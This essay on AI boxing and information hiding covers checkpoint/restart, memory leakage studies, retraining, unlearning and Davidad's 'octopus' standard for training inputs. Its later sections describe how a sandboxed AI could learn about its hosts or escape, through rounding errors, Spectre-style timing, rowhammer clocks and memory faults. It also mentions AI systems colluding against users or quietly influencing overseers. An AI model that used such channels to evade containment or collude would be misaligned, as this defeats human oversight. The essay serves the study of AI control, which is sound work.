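Well before the debate over human models, Eric Drexler considered what an AI could learn from a series of tasks. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed compressing a very capable learning system until it contained as little knowledge as possible, then teaching each copy one speciality from material that people had audited. Drexler recognised that some tasks would carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He therefore proposed starting every task from the same saved copy of the system, a method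 he called checkpoint/restart, so that this information "need not be cumulative".

He also described a more relaxed policy that lets the system keep its products, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a standard form. In his example of an engineering system, a separate component called a curator stores designs that are new and perform well, and later sessions look them up.

The standard form matters because the AI could otherwise store information in the order of its lemmas. The order of a library of 10,000 lemmas can hold log₂ 10,000!, or about 118,000 bits, enough for many counters. Sorting the library by a fixed rule reduces that capacity to zero.

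*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made this part of a wider picture of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. In a 2018 talk of the same name, Drexler described AI systems as doing what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Fixed copies without memory would make "history-blind, single-move decisions", which he thought would make it hard for several systems to collude against their users. He also pointed out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages.

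By then Drexler no longer thought that safety always required ignorance. He argued that a translation program needs broad knowledge of human life but still only turns one text into another. So his services might well contain human models, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. He also expected developers to upgrade services using feedback from their use. Although such a service keeps no memory of its users between tasks, its next version may have learned from all of them.

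### Where information survives

M in the memory bound must include everything from past use that can differ between the start of one session and the start of another, whether or not the designers call it memory.

| What survives | How it reaches a later session | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training on past problems or verdicts changes how the AI responds | Freeze the weights |
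| Notes and libraries | The AI reads them or looks things up in them | Limit their size and fix their order |
| Caches | A server that has kept part of its earlier work answers a repeated prompt faster | Clear them, and give the AI no clock |
| Resubmitted material | A user pastes in an earlier proof, or repeats a problem with one constraint added | Rewrite everything in a standard form |
| Successor models | Developers train a new model on the old one's answers | Train it on material from before the AI was in use |

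Resubmitted material is the hardest to control because the work depends on it. A ten-step investigation can run as ten separate sessions only if someone includes the result of each step in the next problem. By the tenth session, the AI can see the main line of the investigation.

### What assistants with a memory learn

Companies, by contrast, are giving commercial assistants more memory because it makes them more useful. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested how memory affects what users reveal. They took 300 profiles from US census records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and health insurance, and had Claude Sonnet 5 play the users. Each simulated user had 80 conversations with an assistant running on one of four language models.

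After every conversation, the assistant's model added a summary to a record. The assistant could read this record during later conversations in only one of the experiment's two versions. At the end, the same model read the whole record and guessed the user's attributes. On average across the four models, it guessed correctly 59.3% of the time when the assistant had been able to read the record and 53.3% when it hadn't. Kaneko and colleagues call these percentages leakage, but they measure accuracy rather than improvement over a prior. Several of the attributes have only two possible values, so someone could get a good part of each score by guessing without reading the record.

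The difference arose because the assistant's memory changed what users said. In one case, a user mentioned changing shifts. In a later conversation the assistant assumed that the user worked shifts, and the user agreed and added a detail, which also went into the record. Memory made no difference to how often users revealed attributes in the first conversation or in the opening message of later ones. Once the assistant had replied in a later conversation, users stated an attribute outright in 18.5% of messages if it had a memory and 12.1% if it didn't.

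To test whether this effect compounds, the researchers continued the conversations for ten more sessions and edited out everything the assistant said about certain attributes. New disclosures of those attributes fell by about twice as much as the effect on the next message would predict. Users also couldn't easily keep an attribute private by staying silent. After somebody declined to discuss health insurance, for instance, the model became more likely to conclude that they had none.

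A short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory, and the assistants kept most of the quality they had gained from memory. The instruction worked less well in some cases where a stronger model read the record.

The users were simulated, but a small pilot with people had similar results. Eight participants each had 30 conversations, with the assistant's memory switched on and off in blocks of five. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight attributes, but the model still correctly inferred three to six of these attributes for each person. For all eight people, more attributes first became apparent with the memory on than with it off.

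Something similar could happen with formal problems. If an AI that keeps notes starts its hull designs at a depth of 300 metres because an earlier problem used that depth, the team will either accept the assumption or correct it, and the AI learns something in both cases.

In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied repeated exposure to the same material in AI agents that operate a smartphone by looking at screenshots. The researchers invented 50 users with 25 private attributes each, and put clues to these attributes, such as a blood pressure reading in a health record, into screenshots from 16 apps. A model then had to reconstruct a user's profile from a sequence of about 11 screenshots. In one test, it did this five times in a row with the same screenshots and could see its earlier answers.

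The smallest model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, reconstructed 33.7% of the profile in the first round and 52.3% in the fifth, a gain of 18.6 percentage points. A version about ten times the size gained 9.6 points, and GPT-5-mini gained 8.2. The stronger models may have gained less because they found more in the first round. Cen and colleagues describe this as leakage that compounds, but the later rounds contained no new screenshots, so the mutual information between the screenshots and the profile can't have changed. The models were getting more out of evidence they already had. For an institute, this means notes can be harmful even if they contain only the AI's own thoughts about a single problem.

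### How retraining restores the memory

Kaneko and colleagues found that a model could infer 53.3% of the attributes from an assistant's record even when the assistant had no memory. The model most likely to learn from a domain-restricted AI's record is its own next version. If developers train it on 1,000 stateless sessions and the users' verdicts, it starts every later session with whatever it learned from them.

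A model's weights are also far too large for the memory bound to help. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much weights can store by training models on random data. Random strings have no patterns, so a model that predicts them well must have memorised them. With more data, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

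Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to its own set of models and got about 0.8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train to adapt a finished model to one customer or task. An adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, which may be less than its full capacity.

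The disagreement over how many bits a parameter can store makes no difference to an institute. A year of choices among 16 designs takes about 1,000 bits to record, which would fit in fewer than 300 parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 1,250 at 0.8 bits each. A model with a billion parameters could hold at least 800 million bits.

Morris and colleagues also found that once the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model memorises less of each item and begins to generalise. That may hide a single problem, but not the purposes or habits of the people who chose the problems, since a model that generalises learns the patterns that many problems share.

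#### What developers keep and train on

Whether a session's contents reach a later model depends largely on the developer's data policy. In 2025 OpenAI trained on conversations with the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out. By default it didn't train on data from businesses or from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. In August that year Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats if they allowed it, and keep those chats for up to five years. It would keep the chats of consumers who declined for 30 days. The change didn't affect business and API customers.

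Cen and colleagues report that, by default, providers may keep API data in abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and may keep some stored conversations longer. Deleting logs soon limits who can read them later, but does not affect a model already trained on them. Outsiders can also override retention policies. In May 2025, the US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order stayed in force for several months.

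An institute that runs its own copy of a model could forbid any training on past sessions, but it would then give up the improvement that products like Cursor's get from their users.

### What private training and unlearning can remove

An institute that does want to retrain could use private training, which applies differential privacy to the training process. The software calculates how each example would change the model's parameters and scales down any change larger than a fixed limit. It then sums the changes for a batch and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. No single example can then have much effect on the finished model.

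This would probably keep the model from reproducing the exact dimensions of a hull that appeared in one problem. But suppose training extracts only the number of type A problems among 100, with enough noise to give each problem an epsilon of 1. The noise is typically about 1, while the counts for the two purposes differ by about 20. The model would still reveal the institute's purpose about 97% of the time, compared with 98% without the noise. Hiding the purpose would require a privacy guarantee that covers all 100 problems together.

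Unlearning means trying to remove data from a model after training. The only exact method is to train again without the data. Developers can reduce the computation this takes if they plan ahead, for example by splitting the data among 20 smaller models that vote on each answer, so that only one needs retraining. Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. They take less computation, but passing a test doesn't prove that the information is gone, and researchers have often recovered supposedly removed material with a little further training.

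Even exact unlearning removes only the data someone asks to remove. If the institute had ten of its 100 problems deleted and the model retrained, the remaining 90 would still reveal the institute's purpose 97% of the time. Unlearning also has to cover every successor, because a newer model trained on the old one's answers may have learned the same patterns without ever seeing the original problems.

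The most reliable way to erase everything is Drexler's checkpoint. If the institute saved a copy of the AI before sending its first problem, it can go back to that copy at any time, and nothing the AI learned from its users will be in the weights. Going back would also erase whatever skill the AI had gained since then. The institute could keep the proved lemmas in a sorted library and give that to the restored copy, but the AI would again see from the library what people had been asking for.

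## Choosing problems that carry no facts about humans

Padding, delays and memory limits are ways to hide, slow or erase the facts about people that problems contain. A stricter approach is to use only problems that never contained any. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad, proposed a standard for this in a December 2022 post, *Side-channels*. He argued that if developers met two conditions, an AI trained for one task couldn't learn any particular fact about, say, human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

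### Davidad's two conditions

One condition is that every training input should be just as likely in another universe where the AI's builders were "octopus minds made of organosilicon" and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early picture of the atom in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits.

If an input has probability p in our world and q in the octopuses' world, seeing it multiplies the odds that humans built the AI by p/q. The standard requires p = q, so that no input changes the odds. Even small differences between p and q compound over many inputs. If each of 1,000 independent inputs were 1% more likely in our world, together they would multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

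Measuring what a transcript reveals about human nature would require knowing the probability of each possible transcript for every way humans might have been. Davidad's standard requires these probabilities to be the same however humans had turned out, so nobody has to calculate them. But designers still have to judge whether they are the same, without being able to observe another species that builds AI.

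The computation must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The AI gets no clock, no network and no source of randomness, and it runs on error-correcting memory. A program that needs random numbers can calculate them from a starting number, called a seed, but the seed is also an input. A seed of 0 would probably pass the octopus test, but 42, which programmers often use, would fail because it comes from a joke in a human novel.

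Davidad's best example is the board game Go, which DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. He thinks this may be why people tend to feel that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero would be harmless. His second example, which he considers riskier but more useful to engineers, is a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with semi-rigid objects of random shapes. A careless designer could leak information about humans by setting gravity to Earth's 9.81 metres per second squared or taking the shapes from a catalogue of machine parts. Even Go is a human invention, so choosing it reveals a little about who chose it.

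Davidad didn't think developers met either condition by default, and he thought it was worth pressing them to meet even one. Data sets such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, don't meet the first condition.

### Why a pure function cannot look outside

Engineers often say that side channels are inevitable. Davidad agrees about information leaving a computer, because somebody outside can use a precise clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor. His argument concerns information going in:

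1. A pure function gives exactly one output for each input, as addition does.
2. If a machine computes the function correctly, the result is the same on any other machine, so it can't depend on the building, the date or the people nearby.
3. An AI running deterministically is part of such a function. The inputs fix everything it computes along the way, including whatever serves as its beliefs.
4. So it can learn about the outside world only from its inputs, combined with what it considered likely beforehand.

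Information theory has a matching result, the data-processing inequality. If S is the secret, X is all the inputs and f is any function, then

I(S; f(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

If an AI's inputs contain no information about a secret, the AI cannot learn the secret from them, however intelligent it is. Davidad wanted to counter the assumption that a superintelligent AI could work out any physical fact by pure reasoning. He allowed that the AI might learn that its host has at least a certain amount of computing power, but doubted even that, because the host might skip or fake some of the work.

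The argument is valid, but the octopus test hides only what distinguishes humans from other possible builders. An AI might still guess, without any evidence, that whoever inspects its work gets tired, since that is probably true of most evolved creatures.

It also covers training better than use. Once an institute sends its own problems, those problems are inputs, so even a perfect sandbox delivers them to the AI with everything they reveal. Davidad also accepts that the AI can influence people through its outputs, perhaps without their noticing. If people's reactions shape the next problem, that problem gives the AI information about those reactions.

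### Objections from real hardware

#### Number formats

Computers round fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, so adding 0.4 three times still gives 100. If the machine adds the three 0.4s together first, it gets 1.2, and the total is 101. One commenter on Davidad's post noted that when eight processor cores share a long sum, the rounding errors reveal how they divided it. With enough such clues, an AI might identify its processor and perhaps guess where to attack it.

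Determinism doesn't prevent this, because the machine rounds the same way every time. The rounding rule is part of the function and must also pass the octopus test.

Davidad replied that any builders would probably arrive at binary numbers and at floating point, which stores a number as some digits and a scale. He would have worried slightly more about the ten-digit decimal words of ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. He also guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have subnormals, a way of storing numbers very close to zero. If so, an AI that finds subnormals gains at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of evidence that its builders are human. The commenter answered that many such details, including how infinity and negative zero are handled, each reveal a few bits.

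Humans haven't settled on one number format. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes several that neural networks use, including two 16-bit formats that divide their bits differently between digits and scale. This variety weakens Davidad's reply, though the choice of format reveals information about computers and very little about human psychology. A designer could remove much of that information by using only whole-number arithmetic, but the computation would probably be considerably slower.

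#### Processor leaks

Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces can remain in its fast memory. In Spectre attacks, a program detects these traces by timing its own memory accesses, which lets it read data it has no permission to see. Another commenter, redex, raised Spectre because the attacker here is the program inside the sandbox.

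Davidad replied that such attacks need something that varies between runs, such as a timer or memory shared between processes. He was confident that without these, the attacks would be "robustly impossible". A later comment suggested a substitute for the timer. Rapidly writing to one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, called rowhammer, probably depends on how fast the writes come. A program could insert an instruction between the writes, count how many rounds it takes to flip a bit, and so estimate how long the instruction took. The commenter didn't claim that this would work, only that nobody could rule out something similar working.

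An AI with even a crude clock might be able to measure the length of a day by timing its own work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 language models, reports that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because midday heat affected the processors.

The same comment called Davidad's argument "a bit circular", since information can get in only through nondeterminism, and he assumes that developers have removed it. That is fair, but the argument lets engineers test whether a computation is deterministic instead of having to work out what a brilliant AI might deduce. They can run the same computation on two machines and compare the intermediate results. If heat or leftover data affected one run, the results should differ. A design flaw common to both machines could escape this test, so it is better to use two kinds of processor.

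Davidad cited blockchains as a precedent, because their programs must be deterministic for many computers to agree on the result. He claimed that AI developers could also make programs deterministic on GPUs, the processors that train most AI models, with no noticeable loss of speed. Computers that work in a fixed order sometimes have to wait for each other, but he pointed out that developers already tolerate this in large training runs.

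Google's practice since then supports him. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on its first Gemini models, describes a "fully deterministic infrastructure" that let engineers replay computations to find faulty hardware. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system now immediately repeats any training step with suspicious results and compares checksums (short summaries of each processor's intermediate work). Google does this to catch broken machines, but a developer could use the same comparison to check that only the inputs had affected an AI.

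#### Memory errors

A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and software can detect such flips. Davidad cited a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and he put the training of GPT-3 at 1 to 3 million device-hours. The largest number of faults on those figures is

20 × 3,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.06

He concluded that an AI in training probably gets zero bits this way.

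That estimate is too low for the hardware that trains large models now. *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory* (Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues), a study of two supercomputers, uses "device" to mean a single memory chip, and one processor may depend on dozens of chips. *RangeGuard* (Ko and colleagues) cites a 54-day Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs that was interrupted 72 times by memory errors the hardware couldn't correct. That is about 3,400 interruptions per billion GPU-hours, 170 times Davidad's highest figure. At the same rate, his GPT-3 run would have had between 3 and 10 interruptions.

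Those errors stopped the job. If engineers restart from a saved copy and repeat the work exactly, the resulting AI is the same as if the errors had never happened. Silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without warning, matters more for leakage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) says that Meta reported six such incidents in a 54-day run and that Google expected one every week or two when training Gemini.

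Davidad's second defence was that the flipped bits are "about as random as they come" and carry no useful information about life on Earth. Later that month, the post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* built on this by arguing that nobody can learn anything from pure noise, and that the remaining errors therefore couldn't help an AI escape.

Hardware errors aren't purely random, however. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), silent corruption usually comes from hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after enough wear. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, in which Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven machines. *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, by Ferreira, Levy and colleagues, reports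 4.4 million corrected memory errors on a supercomputer, more than half of them from 8 of its 2,592 nodes.

The rate of errors can depend on location. One of the two supercomputers that Sridharan and colleagues studied stood at 7,300 feet in New Mexico, where the flux of neutrons from cosmic rays was 4.39 times that at the other's site in Tennessee. They found that altitude significantly affected the faults in one type of memory. An AI that could count such faults might learn something about the altitude of its data centre.

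The evidence therefore contradicts "zero bits", but not Davidad's bet that a careful lab's AI would learn no virology through side channels. Knowing its altitude wouldn't teach an AI anything about viruses or how inspectors read proofs. Developers could also catch most silent errors by repeating every training step on a second machine, which would double the computation.

### What the standard costs in usefulness

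The post on AI boxing claimed that such a sandbox would have no performance penalty. That may be nearly true of computing speed, but critics objected that the sandbox would limit the work the AI could do. To design a better processor, an AI needs to know in detail how current factories make chips, which tools are available and how compilers work. It also needs a description of what counts as a working processor, preferably with some discussion of the trade-offs. To do the whole job, it would also have to buy land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits.

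Very little of this would be the same under different physics. Our chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and our clothing industry would look different if people lived under water. The table sorts a few tasks by how much such changes would probably affect them.

| Task | What the AI must be given | Equally likely from the octopuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go against itself | The rules | Roughly |
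| Moving random objects in a simulator | Newton's laws | Probably |
| Finding a faster way to multiply matrices | Arithmetic | Probably |
| Designing an enzyme | Our chemistry | No |
| Designing a processor | Our factories and tools | No |

The supporter who faced this objection agreed that it might be a big concern but still wanted to test how much a confined AI could do.

### Must a useful AI learn what its users want?

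The choice of problems doesn't have to reveal what the answers are for. Suppose an institute sends the AI a list of problems that somebody fixed before the institute chose its purpose. It sends them in a fixed order, whatever the AI answers. The transcript is then the same whether the institute works on batteries or submarines, so it leaks 0 bits about the purpose, however long the list is. Staff look up the answers they need, as engineers once looked up logarithms in printed tables.

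The obstacle is cost, because the list has to include the problems that people will turn out to need. If a design has 20 details with two options each, it has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. At one cent per problem, covering them all costs about $10,500. With 40 details, it costs about $11 billion. The number of problems also grows exponentially in investigations with several steps. If each answer could lead to any of four follow-up questions, the tenth follow-up alone has 4¹⁰ versions, again about a million.

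Asking for general methods lets the staff solve some practical problems without describing them to the AI. For example, the list could include finding a faster way to solve any set of linear equations. The staff could then run the method on their own computers with the real dimensions of a hull, which the AI would never see. They would have to confine the AI's program so that it couldn't leak those dimensions, as the customer in Lampson's paper had to confine a program written by someone else. A general method doesn't help when the particular case is the hard part, as it often is in designing an enzyme.

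If people pick 1,000 problems from a million candidates, the counting bound still allows their choice to reveal up to about 11,400 bits. If the institute's founders wrote the list, some of those bits may be about the institute. People with no connection to the institute would reveal only their own tastes and those they have in common with others, such as the taste in theorems that mathematicians largely share.

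This leak happens once and grows only if somebody updates the list. Adding ten problems a year from 1,000 candidates reveals up to 78 bits each time. A program could instead generate every statement up to a certain length in a formal language. Nobody would then choose individual problems, but people would still have chosen the language, and almost all the statements would be pointless.

### Hiding facts from a better learner

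In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano considered hiding facts about humans from an AI to encourage honest answers. He thought some leakage was inevitable. He also thought hiding information wouldn't help at all if the AI learned to translate from its own picture of the world into the human one, because the examples that train it to answer questions already show what the human picture is like. Those examples would fail the octopus test, so Davidad's standard would rule out that kind of training.

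Christiano objected more broadly that the plan resembled "security through obscurity", or protecting a system by hiding how it works. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows the design and protect only a key, which they can replace if it leaks. Human psychology is more like the design, because nobody can replace it once an AI has worked it out. Christiano worried about relying on a fixed set of facts staying hidden while AI systems become more sophisticated. He did hope that an AI would find its training process too complex to predict, but he imagined adding more AI systems to that process so that its complexity could also grow.

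Davidad's argument answers this objection only if developers meet his conditions exactly. A better learner gains nothing if the inputs contain no information about people, but if they contain even a little, it can get closer to the limit that the data-processing inequality sets on what any learner can extract. For example, GPT-5 identified more Netflix users than the older method did from the same ratings. So even if a developer finds that today's AI can't infer anything about its inspectors from a set of problems, the next version might.

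Christiano conceded that hiding information about humans breaks his particular arguments for why honest answers would be hard to train. He could imagine coming back to the idea if every other approach failed, but wrote that he was "not nearly that desperate yet."
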